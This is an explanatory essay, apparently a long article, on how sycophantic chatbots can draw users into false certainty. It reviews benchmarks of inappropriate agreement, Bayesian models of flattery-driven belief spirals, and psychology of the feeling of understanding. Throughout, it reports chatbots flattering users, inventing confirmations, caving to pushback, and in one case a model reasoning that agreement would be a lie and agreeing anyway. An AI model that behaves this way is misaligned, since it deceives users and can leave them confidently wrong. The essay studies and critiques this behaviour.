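The effect was smaller when Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user right before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

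In their test of length alone, a 32,000-token conversation about unrelated science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. Conversations that revealed what a user was like raised it by about 2 points, even when that user was someone other than the current user. But in the study by Jain and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more agreeable (by 15 and 9 points) after long stretches of impersonal synthetic chat. Personal content has a more consistent effect than length, but no rule holds for every model. In 2025, OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

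Personal details about the user may also change a chatbot's tone more reliably than its judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization made nine models align more with the user emotionally, but its effect on their independence depended on the role they played.

### When users push back

Many models also give way when a user insists. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 7.0% of replies to medical questions in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.5% in single exchanges. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that on matters of opinion, models typically start balanced and drift towards the user's side within five turns.

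Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied much more pressure in *SPINE*. Their simulated user was sure of something false, for example that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. It never conceded and brought a new argument each turn for up to 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25 of 100 such questions by the fifth turn and on 65 by the twenty-fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 51 to 97 over the same turns. These totals include questions that the models got wrong from the start, two for GPT-5.6 Terra and six for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

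Such totals can only rise, because a longer conversation gives the user more attempts. The extra attempts may fully explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, which failed on 25% of the questions in the first five turns and on 27% of the remaining ones in the next five. Gemini failed on 42 of the 49 questions it still had right after five turns. Extra attempts alone can't explain such a steep rise, so the earlier pressure probably weakened its later replies.

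Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, depending on the model, this reasoning still contained the correct position, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. In the traffic light conversation, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, then agreed anyway.

Few real users argue like this for 25 turns, and in a validation loop they seldom need to, because the chatbot is already moving toward their view. Their phrasing may still matter. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the message signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when it signalled a lot. If users sound less open as they become more certain, chatbots will challenge them less, even though they need it more.

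### Two accounts of the loop

In Dohnány and colleagues' framework, bidirectional belief amplification, the loop needs both the chatbot's tendencies and the user's. The chatbot tends to agree, adapt to the user and play whatever part the conversation implies. The user tends to favour comforting conclusions and information that confirms what they already believe.

The researchers' simulation about the missed lunch tests only part of the framework. They paired users with different levels of paranoia with six versions of the chatbot, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions, and ran each of the 30 pairings ten times. They then estimated how strongly each side's paranoia predicted the other's, controlling for the pairing, the point in the conversation and the speaker's own earlier paranoia.

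Multiplying the two resulting coefficients (0.45 and 0.37) gives the strength of one round trip from the user to the chatbot and back. If both are in points on the ten-point scale, one extra point of paranoia in a user's message adds about 0.17 of a point to the user's next message. On its own, this effect would fade within a few rounds. Paranoia can keep climbing only if it also persists from one message to the next on each side, or if the personas keep pushing it up.

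The personas are the bigger limitation. Dohnány and colleagues meant them to resemble behaviour that a chatbot might plausibly develop over a long interaction. They therefore assumed that a chatbot can come to reinforce paranoia, and simulated what happens next. The simulation can't show how often this happens with ordinary chatbots, and the researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

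Augustin and colleagues look more closely at the chatbot's side. They took the phrase "amplification spiral" from people who had lived through one, and they propose that it arises when three habits come together:

- Linguistic alignment is copying the user's words and sentence patterns. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, and users then moved gradually towards the model's wording.
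- Hyperpersonalized generation is making new material out of the user's own ideas and history.
- Sycophancy, in this narrower sense, is validating the user without challenging them.

One example, from a news report, shows how sycophancy differs from personalisation. A man asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his eye and agreed completely, which was sycophancy. Then it claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Agreement alone would have left him with a vague suspicion, but these personalised claims gave him specific people and agencies to suspect.

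The distinction matters because a company could remove the flattery and leave the other two habits in place. A chatbot that never complimented the piano teacher could still adopt her terms and build her hunch into a six-week plan. But the spiral is a hypothesis, because Augustin and colleagues cite separate evidence for each habit and no evidence that the three combine to produce delusions. Testing that would mean changing one habit at a time while keeping the other two fixed.

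### Newer models and the case for going along

It is hard to say whether chatbots have become less sycophantic since 2025, because the tests keep changing. The rates of 30% to 73% that Jain and colleagues found without background came from single questions. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations of five messages and five replies, in which a simulated user repeated requests and pushed back. Across eight current models, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ran from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 and 27.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 2026 scenarios were deliberately hard, so the similarity between the two ranges may not mean that sycophancy has stayed the same. When the researchers had two versions of a scenario, they preferred one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed.

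The fault persists, and testing with single questions would miss most of it, since 94% of the failures came after the first reply. The rate of inappropriate agreement also varies widely between models, from 0.2% to 47.9% across the 14 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested on identical questions with no profile.

A simple instruction can reduce sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, the sycophancy failure rate fell to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also became colder. In separate conversations testing how well a model acknowledges what users share, including their feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9% without making it colder, but the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own test.

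Users often want the chatbot to go along with them. A novelist who asks for a convincing conspiracy needs the chatbot to build one, and someone brainstorming names for a café doesn't want an objection to each. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had designed ChatGPT to be supportive and that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Agreement can also be correct. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, no model failed to change its position when the user presented good evidence.

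It is seldom clear in a conversation when brainstorming ends and belief begins. The piano teacher asked for a plan and a letter, and the chatbot reasonably wrote both, but doing so meant treating her hunch as sound. Brooks did try to make the distinction clear. He was no longer asking ChatGPT to play along when he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it told him it wasn't.

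## How can agreement alone make a reasonable person certain?

ChatGPT's denial kept Brooks going because he took it as evidence. If he had taken it as politeness, he would have learned nothing from it about his theory. Two research groups have modeled a user who treats a chatbot's agreement as evidence and reasons flawlessly from it. In both models, this user can become certain of something false.

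Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how a perfect reasoner learns. The reasoner starts with some degree of belief in each possible answer, sees a piece of evidence, and shifts belief towards the answers that made that evidence more likely. With two possible answers, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first answer is true ÷ its probability if the second is true)

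Suppose the piano teacher considers only two possibilities, that evening practice works better or that morning practice does. Suppose also that the better practice time wins 60% of her comparisons between two pupils. If she is undecided, her odds for evening practice are 1 to 1. An evening win multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, which makes her 60% sure that evening practice works better. A second evening win makes her 69% sure, and a morning win would then take her back to 60%. Over many comparisons the better time wins more often, so her belief moves towards the truth.

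This works only if she knows how the assistant selected the evidence. If it compares all the pupils but mentions only the evening wins, she will hear about evening wins whichever time is better, so they should not change her mind. If she doesn't know what the assistant is leaving out, she will keep multiplying by 1.5 and reach a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, even though her arithmetic is correct.

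### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

In the model by Batista and Griffiths, the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot replies with an example. An honest chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and draw the example from the real world. A sycophantic chatbot draws it as if the hypothesis were true. The user assumes the example came from the real world and updates their belief accordingly.

The model also assumes that users state each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it, so someone who is 70% sure of an idea states it 70% of the time. If a thousand piano teachers are each 70% sure that evening practice is better, 700 of them say "evening" in the first round and 300 say "morning". The chatbot draws an evening win for 60% of the first group (420 teachers) and 40% of the second (120 teachers), for a total of 540. The other 460 teachers get a morning win.

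The 540 become 77.8% sure of evening practice, and the 460 drop to 60.9%. The average over all thousand is still exactly 70%.

The numbers were bound to come out this way. Call the hypotheses A and B, and write p(A) for a user's belief in A and p(d|A) for the probability of example d if A is true. The chatbot draws from A as often as users state A, so example d turns up with frequency p(A)p(d|A) + p(B)p(d|B). The same expression is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels:

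average new belief in A
= sum over all examples d of [p(A)p(d|A) + p(B)p(d|B)] × p(A)p(d|A) / [p(A)p(d|A) + p(B)p(d|B)]
= sum over all examples d of p(A)p(d|A)
= p(A)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1. The same argument applies to every later round, so the average never changes. The calculation doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

No individual teacher stays at 70%, though. Every example pushes her belief up or down, and it settles only near 0% or 100%, where another example hardly changes it. If the average is still 70%, about 700 of the thousand teachers must end up nearly certain of evening practice and 300 nearly certain of morning practice. If morning practice is better, those 700 have become nearly certain of something false, whereas an honest chatbot would have led all thousand toward the truth.

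A user can't detect the problem from the examples alone, because their sequence has the same probabilities as one from an honest chatbot in a world where evening practice had a 70% chance of being better. She could detect it only by noticing that the examples tend to agree with what she has just said.

The 70:30 split depends on the assumption that people sometimes state the idea they think less likely. In real conversations, people probably state the one they think more likely. If each teacher always did so, then with the same numbers about 82% of them would end up certain of evening practice. The initial leaning would grow across the group as well as within each person.

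### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. People who thought it was "even numbers going up by two" tended to propose sets such as 8-10-12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule, so learning that these sets fitted didn't show them that their guess was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that participants who more often tested sets that contradicted their own guess were more likely to find the rule and found it sooner.

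Later researchers defended the habit of testing cases that fit one's guess. It can be an efficient way to learn when what one is looking for is rare. But it misleads when the guess is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's puzzle, because every case that fits the guess also fits the truth.

In the new version, where the rule was that all three numbers must be even, the chatbot chose the examples, so the participants' own testing habits mattered less. The 557 participants talked to one of five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which differed only in their instructions. Four of the versions differed in how they chose examples:

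| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which numbers to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot, so the experiment provides no evidence that praise alone prevented discovery. This fits the model, in which the choice of examples causes the harm.

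The random examples may have worked better than the deliberately contradictory ones because they ruled out more wrong guesses at once. A participant who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "going up by equal steps", which is still wrong. An unordered set of even numbers rules out both guesses.

The effect on confidence is the stronger result. People who used the default chatbot were nearly always wrong, yet their confidence rose slightly, by 5.4 points. Among people given random examples, confidence fell by more than half the scale. Most of them hadn't found the rule either, so they were right to doubt themselves. The more important finding may be that the default group's confidence didn't fall when it should have.

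The evidence on discovery is weaker than the fivefold difference suggests. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming examples than with contradictory ones. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = .143). People using the default chatbot did find the rule less often than those given contradictory examples, but that difference was only just statistically significant (p = .043 on a one-sided test). The difference between the default chatbot and random examples is statistically solid, but the comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't listed it among their predictions.

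They also report that the default and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent effects. For discovery, the 90% confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the true difference) ran from −3.4 to 8.2 percentage points, and the effects counted as equivalent if the whole interval lay within 11.9 points of zero. That margin is generous when the two discovery rates are only 5.9% and 8.4%.

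More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People may get fed up and leave when their guesses keep failing. If a sixth of the random group left without a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%. That is still four times the default rate, so dropout can't explain the main difference. It may have distorted the confidence figures more, because nobody knows how sure the missing people were.

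The experiment can't show why the default chatbot produced unhelpful examples. It may have been agreeing with the participant, or it may have defaulted to tidy sequences such as 8-10-12, the obvious illustration of even numbers. The effect on the participant would be the same either way. The task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat a belief they care about.

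### A chatbot that picks the most pleasing reply

Kartik Chandra, a computer scientist at MIT, and three colleagues simulated a more powerful chatbot, which looks for the reply that will most strengthen the user's hypothesis rather than drawing a random example from it. In this model, mentioned earlier, flattering errors did more damage than random ones.

The user faces a question with one true and one false answer, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, sets out the four steps of each round before extending the model:

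1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports a fact. In an impartial round it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. In a flattering round it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it.
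4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot was impartial.

The share of flattering rounds is the chatbot's sycophancy rate. As in the piano teacher's case, each reply that supports the user's opinion multiplies the odds she gives that opinion by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If she starts undecided, her odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1 after *n* more confirming replies than contrary ones. A lead of eleven makes her 98.9% sure, and a lead of twelve makes her 99.2% sure. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's belief in the falsehood ever reaches 99%.

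A chatbot that picks the most pleasing reply never has to give a contrary example, so it can supply twelve net confirmations in twelve replies. In the model by Batista and Griffiths, with the same numbers, a user who stuck to one hypothesis would need 60 rounds on average, because the chatbot would still draw a contrary example 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0% to 100%, according to PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any simulated users spiralled. Under the model's parameters, the chance of spiralling stays below 0.8% however long the conversation lasts, because it requires a long run of misleading facts. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Konigsberg rebuilt the model with 50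 rounds and got similar results, with 44.5% of users deluded at a sycophancy rate of 80% and 50.6% at 100%.

The figure is one half because a chatbot that always flatters and can invent its facts conveys no information about the world, so the two answers are interchangeable and the outcome is a matter of chance. The first opinion that an undecided user happens to voice makes her 60% sure of it, so she is more likely to voice it again. That opinion wins in about 74% of conversations, according to a calculation from the model's parameters.

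Spirals were also significantly more common with a chatbot that had a sycophancy rate of only 10% than with an impartial one. At that rate, the evidence still favours the truth on average, whatever the user believes. But some users see several misleading facts in a row early on, and the occasional sycophantic reply then keeps a few of them from recovering.

### What a truthful chatbot can do

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up, for example by requiring it to cite real sources. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that could report only true facts but chose which of its two facts to mention.

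Even with this restriction, the chatbot can usually support a falsehood that the user has just stated. Each of the two facts has a 60% chance of supporting the truth, so both do in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, at least one fact supports the falsehood, and the chatbot can report it. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact in only 40% of rounds. A user who hears mostly misleading facts, all of them accurate, and believes that the chatbot picked them at random will reasonably conclude that the falsehood is true.

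The chatbot also flatters users who are right. When a user states the truth, the chatbot can find a supporting fact in 84% of rounds, because both facts support the falsehood in only 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). Truthful flattery therefore helps some users and harms others, depending on what they already believe.

The point where help turns into harm follows from the same parameters. Let *q* be the user's belief in the falsehood, which is also how often she states it. If the chatbot flatters in every round, the expected push towards the falsehood, counted in steps that each multiply the odds by 1.5, is:

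q × (0.64 − 0.36) + (1 − q) × (0.16 − 0.84) = 0.96q − 0.68

This is negative while *q* is small, so the conversation tends to lead her to the truth. It reaches zero at *q* = 0.68 ÷ 0.96, or about 71%. Above that, each round tends to take her further from the truth. An undecided user who hears two more misleading facts than correct ones is 69% sure of the falsehood, just below the turning point, and a third takes her to 77%. The paper does not report the 71% figure, which is calculated from its parameters and would change with them.

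The same method gives turning points for other chatbots:

| | Flatters in every round | Flatters in half the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | 50% | 60% |
| Reports only true facts | 71% | 92% |

Truthfulness therefore makes a large difference. If a chatbot flatters half the time and may invent facts, a single misleading reply takes an undecided user to the turning point. If it can state only true facts, she must already be more than 92% sure of the falsehood before the conversation tends to strengthen her belief in it. In the simulations, spirals were much rarer with a truthful chatbot, but they still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose. Even at a 10% rate, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

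The calculation, carried through to the end, implies that about 15% of undecided users would eventually become sure of the falsehood with a truthful chatbot that always flattered, compared with half when the chatbot could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues used sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%, which other researchers had measured in 2025, as a rough guide to real chatbots. But those tests measured whether chatbots favour or give in to a user's view. A chatbot that gives in isn't necessarily searching for the most persuasive reply, so the model's sycophancy rate has no exact counterpart in a real chatbot.

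### Users who know about flattery

A warning might also help. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them but not how often. These users started by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then updated their beliefs about both the question and the chatbot after each reply.

A user could learn about the chatbot from the pattern of its replies. An honest chatbot's facts don't depend on what the user has just said, and even a user who is right will hear contrary facts 40% of the time. If the replies keep changing to match her view, or never contradict her, she can infer that the chatbot is flattering her and give its replies little weight.

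These users spiraled far less often than naive users. PPC Land reports that the chart of their spiral rates goes up to only 1.5%, while the chart for naive users goes up to 60%. Their rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, and it declined once the sycophancy rate passed 60%.

Chatbots that flatter at a moderate rate are the most dangerous because they are right often enough to earn some trust. If a chatbot flatters constantly, the user soon stops believing it, and if it rarely flatters, she mostly hears facts. In between, she has good reason to believe some of what it says but can't tell which parts. Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safe, since it can make the chatbot's agreement more convincing.

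A user who realizes that a chatbot is constantly flattering her avoids the false belief but still doesn't learn the truth. The chatbot is her only source, and she now knows it is worthless, so she remains about as undecided as she was at the start.

When the two remedies were combined, so that informed users talked to a chatbot that reported only true facts, spirals were still significantly more common than the baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% and above. Among these users, the truthful chatbot was also more effective at causing delusions than chatbots that could invent facts. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts sometimes has none that support the user's view, so it has to disagree, which makes it look honest. With the numbers above, if a user stated the falsehood, even a chatbot that always flatters would contradict them in 36% of rounds. That is close to the 40% of rounds in which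 an honest chatbot would contradict a user who was right.

Konigsberg found less danger for informed users, and fewer than 0.2% of them became deluded at any sycophancy rate. But he simulated only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting, each half as long as the originals. In 800 conversations, 0.2% is one or two people, so his simulation is too small to show whether intermediate sycophancy rates are worse.

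Real people who notice flattery don't all react like the informed user. Some become more sceptical, while others accept it as deserved. The informed user also knows exactly how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies, which no real person does, and is unsure only how often it flatters.

### Yes-or-no questions

Chandra and colleagues modeled belief as a choice between two answers. This makes flattery look less harmful in one way, because a user who picks a side at random has an even chance of being right. Most real questions have many possible answers. The result from Batista and Griffiths holds for any number of hypotheses, so if a user starts with ten equally plausible ideas and only one is true, the chance of becoming certain of it is 10%. If the true idea isn't among the ten, the user can't reach it.

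The models' two-answer limit also means that a user can only become more or less confident in a fixed claim, not develop an idea as the piano teacher did. The models explain the rise in confidence but leave out the refinement that makes each new version of the idea seem to justify more confidence.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

In both models the chatbot is the only source of information, but the effect of adding another can be calculated for the Chandra model. Suppose the user also gets one honest fact from elsewhere each round, as informative as the chatbot's facts. If the chatbot always flatters, the turning point rises from 50% to 60% when it can invent facts, and from 71% to 92% when it can't, the same as for a chatbot that flatters half the time. If the chatbot can invent facts, the user would need more than five honest facts per reply to remove the turning point altogether.

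Honest evidence does so little here because each fact is weak. Each supports the truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 40%, so a hundred honest facts move belief, on average, only twenty steps toward the truth. A teacher who had become 99% sure after twelve flattering replies would need about 60 honest comparisons, on average, to become undecided again. But in real life, a single piece of evidence can be much stronger. An error that a mathematician finds in a proof, or a customer's refusal to pay, can outweigh many compliments.

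Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built outside evidence into a different kind of model. They treat belief as something that changes continuously, like the position of a ball on a hilly surface. For a user with no initial leaning, and leaving out random noise, their equation becomes:

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H) − kμ

*H* is the logarithm of the user's odds in favour of the delusion, so it is zero for an undecided user and positive for one who leans towards the delusion. The first term is the feedback loop, whose strength, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, so the loop disappears if either is zero. The second term is the user's own tendency to return to doubt, which grows faster than *H*. In the third term, μ is the authenticity of the outside evidence and *k* is the weight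 the user gives it.

Without outside evidence, the outcome depends on whether *a* is greater than 2*r*. Below that value, doubt always brings the user back to being undecided. Above it, the undecided state is unstable, and even the slightest leaning grows into firm belief or firm disbelief.

Outside evidence tilts the surface, and enough of it removes the valley on the delusional side. With *r* = 0.5, the loop can sustain a delusional belief when *a* exceeds 1. At *a* = 1.5, a deluded user settles at about 83% confidence, and outside evidence (*kμ*) must exceed about 0.33 to dislodge the belief. At *a* = 2, the user settles at about 90%, and the evidence must exceed about 0.90. Strengthening the loop by a third therefore nearly triples the evidence needed to dislodge the belief.

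This result is encouraging, but it rests on two assumptions that may fail when they matter most. The first is that *k* stays the same however deluded the user becomes. A person who explains away contrary evidence in effect lowers *k*, and when it reaches zero, no evidence can help. Brooks explained away experts' silence when he accepted ChatGPT's suggestion that they weren't answering because he was under surveillance.

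The second is that the evidence is independent of the loop, although in this model the chatbot itself retrieves it from the internet. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a chatbot might select only sources that suit the user, in which case the evidence term changes sign for a deluded user and adds to *a*. That user would strengthen the loop by asking for references. The parameters are illustrative, not measured in people, so the model can't show how much evidence a real user would need.

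### Other people

Friends and relatives are the most familiar source of outside evidence. Konigsberg added a second person to the Chandra model, but this person only listens. After 50 rounds with the chatbot, the user talks with the listener for ten rounds, sincerely reporting their own current beliefs about the facts. If the chatbot always flattered, the listener's average belief in the truth ended up 11.4 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial. If the chatbot could report only true facts, the difference was 1.6 points.

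Informed users, who were almost never deluded themselves, had nearly the same effect on the listener as naive users. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, the differences were 9.4 and 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that scepticism protects the user but hardly anyone else, and suggests that listeners find it harder to recognise an informed user's moderate views as biased.

The listener trusts both kinds of user completely, so that explanation doesn't fit the model. A simpler explanation is that neither kind can teach her much. An informed user has learned to ignore the chatbot and is still roughly undecided. Naive users are divided between the truth and the falsehood, and their errors largely cancel out when averaged. In both cases, the listener doesn't get the knowledge that a user of an impartial chatbot would have passed on. Much of what Konigsberg calls contagion is therefore missing information,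 and only naive users regularly pass on a falsehood with confidence.

A friend can also disagree with a user. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, simulated a thousand users in a social network where each user's beliefs move towards those of their contacts. Without intervention, the group stayed deluded. When they turned a small share of the best-connected users into "teachers", who learn the truth and ignore social pressure, the average belief eventually left the delusional state. If the teachers started out wrong, a few who learned quickly rescued the group sooner than many who learned slowly.

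The rescue follows from the model's assumptions. The teachers become steadily more certain of the truth, without limit, and nobody can change their minds, so their influence must eventually overcome the group's delusion. The model's contribution is an estimate of how long this takes. The formula was accurate for most kinds of network but failed for one with tightly knit clusters, where most of a person's contacts also know one another, as in many real groups of friends.

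Brooks had other people to consult. His four friends encouraged him, but his brother told him to stop. Brooks took his brother's objection back to ChatGPT, which explained it away. Another person's opinion helps less if the user asks the chatbot how to interpret it, and neither network model includes this step.

### Counting the same opinion many times

The Chandra model's result depends mostly on the assumption that a naive user counts each reply as a new fact. Twelve independent facts that each favor a claim 60:40 do justify 99% confidence in it. But twelve approving replies from one chatbot in one conversation may be one opinion repeated. A user who treated them that way would multiply her odds by 1.5 only once and stop at 60%.

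This is hard to judge in real conversations because the replies do more than repeat that the user is right. ChatGPT gave Brooks a name for the theory, then a program, then an application to encryption, and each looked like a separate success. The piano teacher's plan, workbook and letter also differ enough from one another for each to feel like another reason to believe.

Real people aren't necessarily more vulnerable than an ideal reasoner, although Chandra and colleagues present theirs as an upper limit on human robustness. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports their argument that if such a user is vulnerable, real people should be expected to fare worse. But the naive user calculates perfectly from a false belief about where the replies come from, and she never gets bored, asks a friend or forgets what the chatbot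 said. Real people reason less well, but many also trust a chatbot less than she does, and someone who changes their mind too slowly would need far more than twelve compliments to reach 99%.

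## Why does the exchange feel like progress?

A person can also become convinced without counting the chatbot's replies as evidence. An idea may begin to make sense, so that checking it no longer seems necessary. The piano teacher could discount every compliment and still feel that she understands how children remember music.

Psychologists and philosophers studied this sense of understanding long before chatbots existed. Their work helps explain why a validation loop feels productive, though much of its application to chatbots is still conjecture.

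### How does a zipper work?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand ordinary things. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote explanations of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

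Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies found the illusion in children and experts.

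One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to pair it with a phone and doesn't care about radio waves. The piano teacher's six-week plan tells her how to use bedtime practice. She could describe a typical week of it to any parent, and could easily mistake this fluency for knowing whether and why bedtime practice helps.

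Receiving explanations may make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Brooks could get an answer to any question about chronoarithmics within seconds, which may have felt much like knowing the answer himself.

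However, the drop in ratings is not a precise measure of ignorance. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people more cautious in general, as well as showing them which parts of a zipper they can't describe. In a validation loop, the chatbot does most of the explaining, so the user may go weeks without an experience that has this effect.

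### A signal to stop thinking

Many philosophers of science have said that a good explanation gives understanding. The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) objects in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of understanding is largely a kind of confidence, strengthened by hindsight, and that neither confidence nor hindsight has much to do with truth.

His evidence about confidence comes from a 1977 experiment in which people picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time but were right only 73%. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

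The evidence about hindsight comes from people's predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the visits, people estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they generally remembered them as more accurate than they had been. After three to six months, 84% of participants showed this bias.

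When a chatbot turns a user's vague remark into a precise one within seconds, hindsight could also lead the user to believe that the precise version is what they meant. Brooks could have taken the claim about mathematics and physical reality as his own insight after ChatGPT developed it from his comment about a 2D approach. This is conjecture, because the experiment dealt with forecasts of public events rather than rewritten ideas.

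Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does harm because people stop looking once they have it. Alchemists presumably had it, and so did the physician Galen when he traced melancholy to black bile. But the feeling also accompanies true theories, as when Darwin called natural selection a satisfactory explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) similarly argues that scientists may overestimate the depth of their understanding, as Keil's participants did.

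In *The Seductions of Clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen (2021) explains why people would rely on the feeling of clarity even though it is an imperfect signal of understanding. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a rough way to decide when they have thought enough. They keep going while they feel confused and move on once things seem clear. Anything that creates a feeling of clarity without understanding can therefore lead them to stop before they find the flaws in an idea.

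He distinguishes two feelings that make up clarity. Cognitive epiphany is the feeling of scattered facts suddenly fitting together. Cognitive facility is the continuing ease of explaining new cases and seeing connections. Conspiracy theories offer both, because one hidden plot can explain almost any event. Their inventors can also make them as satisfying as they like, since the theories don't have to be true. A flat-earth filmmaker told CNN that life and the universe were "now more manageable".

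Nguyen writes mostly about deliberate manipulators, but he allows that an environment can have the same effect without anyone intending it, as when a superb pastry shop tempts someone on a diet. A chatbot trained partly on users' approval fits this description. The piano teacher has her epiphany when the remark about sleep seems to explain her pupils. She then gains facility as bedtime practice turns out to apply to other instruments and to languages. The chatbot supplies most of this facility, but she experiences it as the power of her idea.

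Nguyen calls the claim that clarity ends inquiry a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. It can fit people who talk to a chatbot for hundreds of hours, because most of those hours can go into building on an idea, which is easier once its truth seems settled. Brooks is a harder case because he asked again whether his idea was true more than 50 times. The hypothesis fits his case only if each reassuring answer gave him enough clarity to stop questioning the idea for a while.

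### A borrowed "aha"

People can transfer a feeling of insight to an unrelated claim. *The Dark Side of Eureka* (Laukkonen et al., 2020) reports experiments in which people read statements containing a scrambled word. Solving the anagram revealed what the statement said but gave no evidence for it. Yet when it produced an "aha" moment, people rated the statement as truer, even if it was false.

Something similar may happen when a chatbot names a user's hunch or connects it with another field. The connection can be a real discovery, as the link between sleep and memory might be for the piano teacher. She may then transfer the pleasure of learning something true to her untested idea about evening practice. The experiment makes this plausible, but solving an anagram takes a few seconds and some effort, while a chatbot user mostly reads.

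### Better text, same idea

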